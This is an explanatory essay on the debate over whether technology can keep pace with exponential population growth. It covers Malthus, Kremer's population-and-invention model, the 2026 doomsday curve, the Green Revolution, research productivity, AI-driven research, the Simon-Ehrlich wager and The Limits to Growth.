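# Can technology keep pace with exponential population growth, or must population be limited?

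## Malthus's argument and the arithmetic of growth

Economists, philosophers and natural scientists have disagreed about the relation between population and resources since the eighteenth century. A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year keeps doubling, and eventually outgrows any fixed supply of food, land or energy. Some argue that the supply grows too, because people invent better ways of producing things and move into new territory. Others argue that no supply can keep doubling for ever, so people must eventually have fewer children or die sooner.

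The dispute has lasted because both answers have solid support. World population is now above eight billion, roughly eight times its size in 1800, and most people live better than their ancestors did. But the arithmetic of doubling is sound. The disagreement is mostly about facts that nobody can yet observe, such as birth rates several centuries from now, and about how far ahead to look.

### Godwin, Condorcet and Malthus

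The modern argument began as a dispute about utopia. In 1761 Robert Wallace, a Scottish minister, recommended common ownership of goods as a cure for most social evils, then abandoned the idea because he thought such a comfortable society would overfill the earth. William Godwin, an English political philosopher who expected reason to make government and inequality unnecessary, gave two replies in *Political Justice* (1793). First, he argued that population regulates itself. People marry early and raise many children where food is easy to get and wages are high, as in America, but delay marriage where low wages make them fear poverty. Second, he argued that the danger, if it existed, was remote. Three quarters of the habitable globe lay uncultivated, and "myriads of centuries of still increasing population" might pass before the earth ran short of food. He would leave the problem to later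 generations, who he expected would find remedies.

The French mathematician Condorcet, in *The Future Progress of the Human Mind*, part of a book he finished while hiding from the revolutionary government, expected invention to produce more and more from less and less land. But he recognized that prosperity would increase the population, that the population might outrun its food, and that society might then swing forever between good times and bad. He thought that day was very far off, and that if it came, people would by then understand that their duty to the unborn lies "not in giving life, but in giving happiness", and would not fill the world with miserable people. He therefore held two positions that later writers set against each other, relying on technology for as long as it could keep up with population and on voluntary restraint after that.

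Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, thought both men had the timing badly wrong. *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) started from two premises: people need food, and the attraction between the sexes will not fade. Where food is plentiful, births will therefore exceed deaths by a steady proportion, and population will grow in what he called a geometrical ratio, in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. Food, he argued, grows at best in an arithmetical ratio, in which each period adds the same amount. He took the speed of unchecked growth from the United States, where the population had doubled in about twenty-five years. If population and food both start at 1, and every twenty-five years population doubles while food grows by 1, then after 225 years population is 512 and food is 10.

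A gap between population and food supply never actually opens, because nobody can live on food that does not exist. Malthus divided the checks that hold population down into two kinds. Preventive checks lower the number of births, as when people see that they cannot support a family and put off marriage. Positive checks raise the number of deaths through hunger, disease and war. In 1798 he held that every check came down to misery or vice (he expected people who married late to find other sexual outlets in the meantime). By this reasoning, Godwin's society of equals would breed faster than any other and so bring back scarcity and inequality within a few generations. Malthus accepted Condorcet's description of swings between good times and bad and disputed only the date, since he thought they had been going on for as long as anyone had written history.

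The arithmetical ratio is the weakest part of Malthus's argument. In a recent commentary, *Limits to Growth*, Goff finds it unclear how Malthus arrived at the ratio and suggests that he may have chosen it to make the point easy to follow. But Goff adds that the argument doesn't need it, since any growth in food that is slower than exponential eventually gives the same result. To answer Malthus, a critic therefore has to show that harvests can keep rising by a constant percentage or that population will stop doing so, not just that harvests have risen faster than a straight line.

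Malthus partly conceded the second point in the preface to his second edition, dated 1803, where he recognised a check that "does not come under the head either of vice or misery". He called it moral restraint, meaning late marriage with chastity beforehand. In this revised argument, poverty is a consequence of people failing to restrain themselves rather than a law of nature. As Goff notes, the first edition proposed no population control, although people now associate such measures with Malthus, and its main practical advice was to cut back the Poor Laws, England's system of relief for the poor, which he thought encouraged births without reducing poverty.

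### Exponential growth and doubling times

The modern name for Malthus's geometrical ratio is exponential growth: growth by a constant percentage per period. If a quantity starts at Q₀ and grows at a yearly rate r, then after t years it has reached Q = Q₀e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. Solving for the time gives

t = ln(Q/Q₀) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, Q/Q₀ is 2 and ln 2 is about 0.693, which gives the familiar rule that the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage. According to United Nations figures that the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970 and had slowed to 1.2% by 2003, so the first two rows below are close to rates that people have lived through.

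| Yearly growth | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 115 years | 691 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 230 years | 1,382 years |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 2,303 years | 13,816 years |

The problem is hard because the time until a growing population outgrows its food supply increases only with the logarithm of that supply, so multiplying the supply only adds to the time. An invention that doubles the world's food adds one population doubling time. The next doubling of food adds the same amount of time but requires twice as much extra food as the first. Slowing population growth is far more effective, because cutting the growth rate to a tenth makes every doubling take ten times as long.

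To test Godwin's optimism, suppose that people cultivate the other three quarters of the habitable globe, that the new land is as good as the old, and that the yield of every acre rises tenfold. Food production is then forty times what it was. A population growing at 1% a year uses up the whole gain in ln(40)/0.01, or about 370 years. For the same gain to last a myriad of centuries, which is a million years, a world of one billion people would have to start by adding fewer than 4,000 people a year. Godwin may have had growth this slow in mind, since he expected growth to slow by itself, but then the gain would last mainly because of the slow growth, not the empty land. Malthus made the opposite point about living things in general, whose seeds, if they all grew, "would fill millions of worlds in the course of a few thousand years". According to the table, human beings increasing at 1% a year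 would fill a million worlds in under fourteen centuries.

### Why a head start does not help

Technology may increase the supply too, but whether that is enough depends on how the supply grows. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any polynomial growth, meaning growth as a fixed power of time, such as t² or t³.

In a hypothetical example, a population starts at 1 unit and grows by 1% a year. Its resources grow with the cube of time and have an unrealistically large advantage, since after t years they can support a trillion times t³ units of population.

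| Years | Population | Population the resources can support | Resources per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 10¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 300 | 20 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3,000 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| 5,000 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.25 × 10²³ | 24 |
| 6,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²³ | 0.002 |

The lines cross after about 5,340 years. With a head start a million times larger, they cross after about 6,790 years, less than 1,500 years later.

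Resources per head begin to fall in year 300, long before the crossing. A quantity that grows as t³ has a yearly growth rate of 3/t, which is 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000, while the population keeps growing at 1%. A higher power would delay this fall but not prevent it, because the growth rate of tⁿ is n/t, which shrinks towards zero for any n. The cube matters because a civilisation spreading outwards in all directions at a limited speed, such as that of light, could reach a volume that grows as t³.

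### The Malthusian trap

The arithmetic shows only that growth must stop. Malthus also argued that it stops through a feedback between income, births and deaths, which determines how well people live afterwards. When average income rises, people marry earlier and more of their children survive, so births go up and deaths go down. At some level of income, births equal deaths and the population just replaces itself. Economists call this the subsistence income, though people living on it need not be close to starvation. In a society where people marry late, births match deaths at a higher income, so the ordinary person lives better.

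If someone invents a better plough and doubles the harvest, income rises above subsistence, births exceed deaths, and the population grows. The amount of land stays the same, so each additional worker adds less than the one before, and income per head falls until it is back at subsistence. The country then has more people, but they are no richer. This is the Malthusian trap, and it also works in reverse. After a plague kills a large part of the population, the survivors have more land each and can earn higher wages.

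In Bostrom's (2009) summary of Malthus, average income can rise in the long run only if the economy grows faster than the population. The growth rate of income per head is roughly the growth rate of output minus that of population. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per head grows by about 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. If both grow by 3%, income per head stays the same, however large the economy becomes. A society can escape this stagnation by raising output growth or lowering population growth.

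Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, grants in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises, but argues that the premises were wrong. Malthus, he says, was watching the start of a burst of growth that each society goes through only once, when death rates fall before birth rates do, and he mistook it for a permanent condition. Farming populations usually grew slowly. At 0.1% a year, a population takes about seven centuries to grow enough to consume a doubled harvest, and a plague, an invasion or another invention is likely to come first. Devereaux adds that living standards depend on more than food. A Roman with an aqueduct and a tiled roof might eat no more than a villager in a thatched hut and still be much better off.

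This is a good argument against the view that the trap made every past society equally poor, but a weaker one against the arithmetic. Devereaux dates the arrival of farming in Britain to about 6,500 years ago. If a single couple's descendants had grown in number by 1% a year since then, there would now be more than 10²⁸ of them. The average growth rate must therefore have stayed far below 1% for thousands of years, and before modern contraception the possible causes were largely the ones Malthus listed.

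### The technology side and the limits side

The technology side holds that invention and expansion can supply a growing population, so births need no limit. The limits side holds that only a limit on births, whether people choose it or a government imposes it, can stabilise the demand for resources in the long run. Both sides can accept the mathematics. Someone on the technology side may think that the ceiling is too far away to matter, or that a growing population is worth having for as long as it lasts. Those on the limits side can welcome every invention and still expect it only to delay reaching the ceiling.

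The Transhumanist FAQ draws a good deal from both sides. It sets out the views of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of the human body and mind. In version 2.1, Bostrom (2003) responds to the worry that longer lives will overcrowd the world, and much of his reply resembles the technology side's argument. He writes that a large population also means that many people enjoy lives they would otherwise not have had, and he invites those who complain of overpopulation to say whose lives should not have happened. He adds that the number of people the earth can keep in comfort depends on technology and on how people share resources. He expects molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical way of building things atom by atom, to make manufacturing clean and space settlement cheaper.

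But if nothing travels faster than light, Bostrom argues, the resources within human reach grow only as t³, while population can easily grow exponentially. Average income would then eventually fall to subsistence, and better technology would delay this only briefly. Longer lives would make little difference, because if everyone lived twice as long and births stayed the same, the population would only about double once. The only way to assure rising average income in the long run is "some form of population control, whether spontaneous or imposed". The population could still grow polynomially, but it would have to grow more slowly than t³, because if it grew as fast as resources, each person's share would stay the same.

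The word "spontaneous" is important in that sentence. In *FAQ*, a draft he posted to a mailing list in July 1998, Bostrom (1998) called population control "the only long-term solution" without saying who would do the controlling, so a reader could easily have taken him to mean laws. The 2003 wording also covers couples who have small families because they prefer them, and the same answer notes that couples in rich countries often have too few children to replace themselves. If that preference lasts and spreads, the limits side is right about the arithmetic and no government has to act. If it fades, or if some groups never share it, the choice between imposed limits and a return to subsistence comes back. Godwin's self-levelling population, Condorcet's duty to give happiness and Malthus's moral restraint were all early versions of spontaneous limits.

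How urgent the problem is depends on the time scale. Over the coming century, growth of 1% a year would multiply the population by 2.7 and growth of 0.1% would add about a tenth, so the outcome depends on harvests, energy, politics and actual birth rates. Over the next few thousand years, the outcome depends almost entirely on the growth rate. After 3,000 years, growth of 0.1% would multiply the population by twenty, while growth of 1% would multiply it by ten trillion, more people than any planet could hold. Even the slower rate cannot continue into the far future. At 0.1% a year, people would outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe in some 160,000 years, about half the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

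## How people and inventions raise the supply of food and resources

People who think technology can keep pace with population growth answer Malthus by pointing first to prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less of it, prospectors look harder for more, and anyone with a workable substitute can sell it at a profit. In seventeenth-century England, firewood grew expensive around the towns, and households and workshops turned to coal. Two centuries later, whale oil became expensive, and refiners learned to make lamp oil from petroleum. The substitute then holds down the price of the original resource, because few people will pay more for whale oil than for kerosene.

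In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), the American economist Julian Simon argued that people want light, heat and telephone calls, and want oil, wood and copper only as means to them. Knowing how much copper is in the ground is therefore not enough to predict how long people can keep making calls. A shortage does harm at first, but it also leads many people to look for solutions, and Simon thought that these usually left the world better off than if the shortage had never occurred. He considered people with the skill and freedom to solve problems the most important resource, and thought that more births meant more of them.

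However, a high price rewards discovery only if there is something to discover. People also pay nothing for resources that nobody owns, such as fish in the open ocean or the air into which they release smoke.

### Farming under population pressure

The Danish economist Ester Boserup described a similar mechanism that works even among farmers who rarely buy or sell. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), she argued that population growth often causes farming methods to change, whereas Malthus took the methods as given and treated them as determining the size of the population. She ranked farming systems by how often people crop the same plot. Under forest fallow, they clear a plot, sow it for a year or two, and leave it for twenty to twenty-five years while the trees grow back. As their numbers rise, they return sooner, first after six to ten years, when only bush has grown, and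 later after a year or two. Eventually they sow every year, and in the most crowded parts of Asia they take two or more crops a year from one field.

Planting land more often can greatly increase the harvest. A village that sows each plot for two years in every twenty-five has 8% of its land under crops at any time. If it grew two crops a year on all its land, it would harvest twenty-five times the area each year, even if the yield of each crop did not improve. But the soil would no longer get a long rest, so farmers would have to plough, weed, manure and irrigate, and each sack of grain would take more hours of work. Boserup thought this was why people with plenty of land did not adopt intensive methods until crowding left them no choice.

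Boserup's account explains how peasant societies fed many more people on the same land, but it does less to explain why people became richer. The economist Michael Kremer objects that if need drives invention, rising incomes should have slowed invention, whereas income and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history. The sequence Boserup describes also has a limit, because a field can produce only so many crops in a year.

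### Kremer's model of population and invention

Simon's theory requires only that a larger population includes more inventors and that everyone can use what one of them invents. It does not require anyone to be desperate. Economists call the design of a better plough nonrival because it serves a thousand farmers as well as it serves ten, whereas a loaf feeds only one family. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this idea with Malthus's assumption about population.

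In his model, technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land produce output. Income per person is

y = A · p^(α−1)

where 1−α is land's share of output. As in the Malthusian trap, population grows until income is back at the subsistence level ȳ, which gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If land's share is one third, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 3, so technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Kremer then assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. The growth rate of technology is therefore g·p, where g is the inventiveness of an average person. Putting the two assumptions together gives

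growth rate of population = g·p / (1−α)

This is faster than exponential growth, because the percentage itself increases, and a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

Technology does keep pace with population in this model, but only in the sense of keeping people alive, since income stays at subsistence throughout.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Over the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer gave less weight to short periods, the estimated effect of population barely changed, but the share of variation it accounted for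 fell to 62%. The figures for early populations are educated guesses from archaeology, but three other sets of estimates showed the same pattern, and random errors in the guesses would tend to hide it rather than create it.

Kremer's second test uses a natural experiment. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges and separated several groups of people for more than ten thousand years. If larger populations invent more, the regions with the most land should have had the most advanced technology when European ships reconnected them.

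| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians hunted and gathered, while Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that chance alone would put the four inhabited regions in this order only one time in 24.

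That is suggestive, but there are only a handful of cases. A larger continent also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. The model also predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. The long population series and the isolated regions are more convincing together than either is alone, because a rival explanation has to account for both.

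### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

If the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, with c as the constant, then the population at time t is

p = 1 / (c·(t* − t))

where t* is a fixed date. This curve is a hyperbola. As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks to nothing and the population becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. The time left is simply one divided by the current growth rate. The radio astronomer von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, did the sum for 1972, when population was growing by just under 2% a year, and got 54 years, which leads to 2026.

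Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had found the same year by a more careful route. They were electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, and they reasoned that animals that cannot communicate compete with one another for food, while people can form coalitions until the whole species plays as one side against nature. More people might then mean faster growth. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

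N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years. The .87 in the date corresponds to mid-November, so the authors could choose Friday the thirteenth.

The three engineers agreed with the optimists about food. Technology had kept up with population for over a hundred generations, and they thought it would do so for at least three more. But they still wanted to limit population, because they expected their descendants to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They called for a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just above two children.

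About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed. In the table below, the actual figures up to 1990 are Kremer's and the later ones are United Nations estimates.

| Year | 1960 equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

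Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the doomsday equation's curve in 1994, roughly halfway to the date. But the growth rate had already fallen behind the equation, which implies growth of 2.1% a year for 1980, when the actual rate was 1.8%. By 2020 the equation required 14% a year, far more than ordinary human reproduction can produce.

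Biology would eventually have limited how fast population could grow, but growth slowed well before reaching that limit, and famine was not the cause. Kremer's fuller model offers an explanation. Population responds slowly to an invention because children take years to grow up and have children of their own. While technology improves slowly, population catches up and income stays near subsistence. Once there are enough inventors, technology improves faster than population can follow, and income per person rises. Higher income at first means more surviving children, but once people are rich enough it means fewer births, because schooling takes longer and time spent on childcare costs more in lost wages. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines because people have become richer.

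The curve had also bent before. Widdowson reports in *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?* that population before 500 BC followed a steeper hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 39 BC, and that the curve based on figures up to 2000 BC would have done so in about 1107 BC. Because the curve has to be redrawn every few thousand years, it is a poor guide to the future, however well it fits the periods between changes.

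### Nitrogen fertiliser and the Green Revolution

Two inventions account for much of the food that fed the twentieth century's growing population. Crops need nitrogen but cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. Nineteenth-century farmers relied on manure, beans and clover, and nitrate shipped from Chile. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the wheat-eating countries would run short of bread within about thirty years unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber did so in 1909 by reacting nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst to make ammonia. Carl Bosch adapted the reaction for industrial production, and his first large factory opened in 1913.

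The effect on yields is visible at Rothamsted, an English research station where scientists have grown wheat on the same field since 1843. Plots without fertiliser give about one tonne of grain per hectare, and well-fertilised plots of modern wheat give about six. In 1999 the energy scholar Vaclav Smil estimated that about two fifths of the people then alive would not exist without synthetic ammonia. Ammonia is a very good example of Simon's argument, because a predicted shortage of nitrate led people to search for a substitute, and they found one made with nitrogen from the air, which nobody will exhaust. However, the hydrogen in ammonia comes mostly from natural gas, and making ammonia takes between 1% and 2% of the world's energy, so farmers now depend on energy instead of scarce nitrate.

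Traditional wheat grew tall, and when fertilised it fell over under the weight of its heavy ears. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, crossed local wheats with a short-stemmed Japanese line, and the new plants stayed upright. India imported the seed in the mid-1960s, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Yields rose from about 0.9 tonnes per hectare before the new seed to 1.3 by 1970–71, and are now about 3.5. This was the Green Revolution, which spread to rice and to much of Asia and Latin America. High prices played a smaller part in it than one might expect from Simon's theory, because American foundations paid for much of the breeding and governments subsidised the fertiliser and irrigation.

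Borlaug thought Malthus's warning still applied. Accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that the new crops had given people a "breathing space" of perhaps three decades, and that the success would not last unless they also curbed population growth. The arithmetic supports him. India's population was growing at about 2% a year, which doubles it roughly every 35 years, so a fourfold increase in yields would keep up for about seventy years. The breathing space has lasted longer than he estimated because yields kept rising after 1970 and Indian families became smaller.

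### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

To keep up with a population that grows by a constant percentage, technology has to improve by a constant percentage too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied how much research this requires. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of an economy or industry divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth going forever.

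"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity, the growth produced per researcher, is falling almost everywhere. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as it did then. In the American economy, research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 or 14 years. Farming is the case closest to Malthus's argument. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Between 1969 and 2009, the number of researchers improving corn seed rose 23-fold. If research on pests and weeds is included, the increase was only about fivefold, and by that broader measure research productivity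 in cotton improved.

Following Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, Kremer modifies his equation so that technology grows at the rate g·p/A^b, where p is the number of people, A is the level of technology, and b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises. If population stays constant, A grows only polynomially, as t^(1/b). When b equals 1, this growth is linear, like Malthus's arithmetical ratio. But if population grows at a steady rate n, technology's growth rate settles at n/b. In this model, technology can keep pace with exponential population growth indefinitely, even though ideas keep getting harder to find, because the number of people looking for them also grows exponentially.

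This is the best mathematical argument that technology can keep pace, but it depends heavily on b. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year and productivity by about 1.5%, so b is roughly 3. Population growth of 1% a year would then improve technology by about a third of a percent a year. In a farming economy where landowners take a third of output, that is only just enough to stop incomes falling. Modern economies depend less on land and would do better. But the United States increased its research 23-fold by moving a growing share of its people and money into research, rather than through population growth, and that share cannot rise forever. Kremer adds that his model leaves out exhaustible resources and any final limit on technology, and he warns readers not to take it as a call for more people.

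Several economists dispute Bloom's measurements. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that he and his colleagues compare each year's growth with that year's research, although agricultural research adds to a stock of knowledge whose benefits arrive over many years. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, add laboratories and equipment to the calculation and find that researchers have become about 1% more productive each year. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. They find that American firms now get more patents from the same amount of research, and that growth has weakened for other reasons. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, firms produce three times as many breakthrough patents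 per research dollar as in 1977, and the likely problem is that inventive firms no longer win customers from less productive ones.

If Fort and colleagues are right, better competition policy could restore some of the lost growth, which would strengthen the case that technology can keep pace with population. But more patents help feed a growing population only if they raise crop yields. Bloom's figures show that each further increase in yields takes more research effort, and this still has to be explained, whether the obstacle is research itself or weak competition.

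### Artificial researchers

Artificial intelligence could supply researchers without waiting for births. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems. This is the feedback Kremer described, except that the added researchers are AI systems instead of people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggested that slower population growth cancelled the explosion that von Foerster's curve predicted, and that AI could bring it back by turning money into researchers. Such a loop would strengthen Simon's expectation of plenty but remove his reason for wanting more births, since invention would no longer depend on the number of people.

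Falling research productivity makes it harder for inventions to raise the supply of food and resources. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites it as a reason to expect that gains from AI may soon slow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI research probably gets harder too, but argues that artificial researchers could increase output by far more than that difficulty reduces it.

How much this would raise the supply of food and goods depends largely on what economists call weak links, tasks that hold up all the others. Suppose a product needs ten tasks that take equal time, and output is one divided by their total time. If machines do five of them instantly, output only doubles. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this kind of bottleneck into a model of the American economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year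 by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, which, like the result for November 2026, is not a literal forecast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by other economists, who find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. In farming, some of the bottlenecks are biological. A computer may design a promising wheat in an afternoon, but a breeder still has to grow it through several seasons to learn how it copes with drought and disease.

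## What prices, models and ecological accounts show about scarcity

If technology has kept ahead of population growth, raw materials should have become cheaper, or at least no more expensive, over the past few decades. In 1980 Julian Simon, the economist who called people the ultimate resource, bet on this against Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist and the most famous advocate of limiting population.

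Ehrlich had made his name with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which foretold dire consequences from population growth and advocated population control, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million, and food per person has risen since, partly because of the Green Revolution. He also offered to take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". He did not think these failed predictions had refuted him. In 2009 he said the book's worst flaw was that it was "much too optimistic", a remark that the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* criticizes.

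### The Simon-Ehrlich wager

Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, and he let Ehrlich choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) describes the bet as a futures contract under which Simon would sell the group the same quantities of metal at the 1980 price on 29 September 1990. Simon would pay the difference if the metals' inflation-adjusted price had risen, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen.

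Simon took the larger risk. The most he could win was the value of the basket, which would happen only if the metals became worthless, while his potential losses were unlimited. In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) treat the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells something he does not own and hopes its price falls before he has to deliver it.

World population grew from 4.4 to 5.3 billion during the bet. The basket of metals cost $1,000 at the start and $1,003.93 at the end, but would have cost $1,580 if it had kept up with inflation. Ehrlich posted a cheque for the difference, $576.07. The metals had become about 36% cheaper in real terms. People sometimes conclude that the fall was 58% because they compare the cheque with the original $1,000. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten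 fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Some of this had little to do with invention. The price of tin, for example, collapsed in 1985 when an international cartel ran out of money to prop it up.

### Other start years and longer price series

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every possible start year from 1900, using the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the ten-year bets and 59.5% of the 25-year bets. The 1980s were among his fifteen worst decades, and 1998 to 2008 was his best.

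This shows that Simon was lucky in his dates, but it is weak evidence of growing scarcity. The 99 ten-year bets overlap so much that they cover only about ten separate decades. The basket also favours Ehrlich when prices swing widely. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $200 of each becomes $400 and $100, so Ehrlich gains 25% even if both prices later return to where they began. His average gain was 12.8% over ten years but only 15% over twenty-five. If metals had been growing scarcer at a steady rate, the longer bets would have gained about 35%. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately for each calendar decade, the two men did about equally well.

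The economist David Jacks has assembled a broader record of 42 commodities, including food and fuel, from 1850. Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, estimates that real prices rose by 41% between 1900 and 2023, by 47% from 1950 and by 16% from 1975. The rise from 1950 was the fastest, at about half a percent a year. But Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that the index was lower in 2024 than in 1980, when prices were high. Of Ehrlich's metals, only copper and chromium cost more than in 1980. A bet begun in 1900 would have favoured Simon for its first 99 years, until China's industrialisation drove prices up.

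The long-run price of raw materials has risen slowly or hardly at all, depending on the dates and materials chosen. Yet the world now produces about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as in 1900, while its population has grown about fivefold. Simon's theory explains how people could use so much more metal at roughly the same price, which Ehrlich's does not explain well. But these prices give less support to Simon's stronger claim that resources become cheaper.

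His followers get a more favourable result by measuring prices in hours of work. Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026) was 636.4 for 2025, against 100 in 1980. But this index multiplies what an hour's work can buy by the size of the population, which has grown by about 85% since 1980. An hour's work therefore buys about 3.4 times as much as in 1980. That is a large improvement in living standards, but better machines can raise wages even while ore becomes harder to find.

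Prices are high again. The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) forecasts a 25% rise in metals prices this year, with aluminium, copper and tin at record highs. It attributes the rise to supply disruptions and to demand from renewable energy, electric vehicles and data centres. The record that the World Bank (2026) reported for metals in May was nominal, so inflation accounts for part of it. A metal's price can also have little to do with geology. Western buyers pay nearly four times the Chinese price for tungsten because export restrictions and American supply-chain policies have split the market, as Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple China's* (2026) explains.

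### The Limits to Growth

A price reflects what traders know and expect over the next few years, so it may give little warning if growth is about to reach a limit. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model to try to look further ahead. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with long-term world problems. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) links Ehrlich's confidence in his bet to his faith in this book.

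The book includes a calculation of how long known reserves of various minerals would last. If a reserve would last s years at a constant rate of use, but use grows at a yearly rate r, it lasts only

ln(1 + r·s) / r

years. Copper reserves in 1970 equalled 36 years of use, and use was growing by 4.6% a year, so they would last 21 years. The table gives the book's figures for the five metals in the wager.

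| Metal | Years left at constant use | Years left with growing use | With growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Nickel | 150 | 53 | 96 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 40 | 28 | 72 |

Many readers took the middle column as a forecast that copper would run out by 1991. The last column allows for the expected discovery of more ore. But even this calculation treats reserves as a fixed stock, when a reserve is only the ore that companies have located and can mine at a profit. Higher prices, better machines and new surveys enlarge it. Since 1970 miners have dug up more than twice as much copper as that year's reserves contained, and reserves are now about three times as large as they were then.

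The model itself, World3, does not depend on the table. It simulates population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100, calculating each step from the previous values. Industry tends to grow exponentially because factories make the machines for more factories. It supplies farms with fertiliser and equipment, and families with medical care, so fewer people die and the population grows. But industry also uses up resources and produces pollution, which after a delay damages crops and shortens lives.

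The crucial assumption in World3 is that extraction requires more capital as resources run down. It takes 5% of industrial capital while most of the original resources remain, and half when only 30% remain. In the "standard run", which continues the trends of 1970, the rising share of capital used for extraction leaves too little investment to replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output per head peaks early in the twenty-first century and then falls, causing food production to fall too. Population keeps rising for a few decades, because a young population has many future parents, and then falls as more people die.

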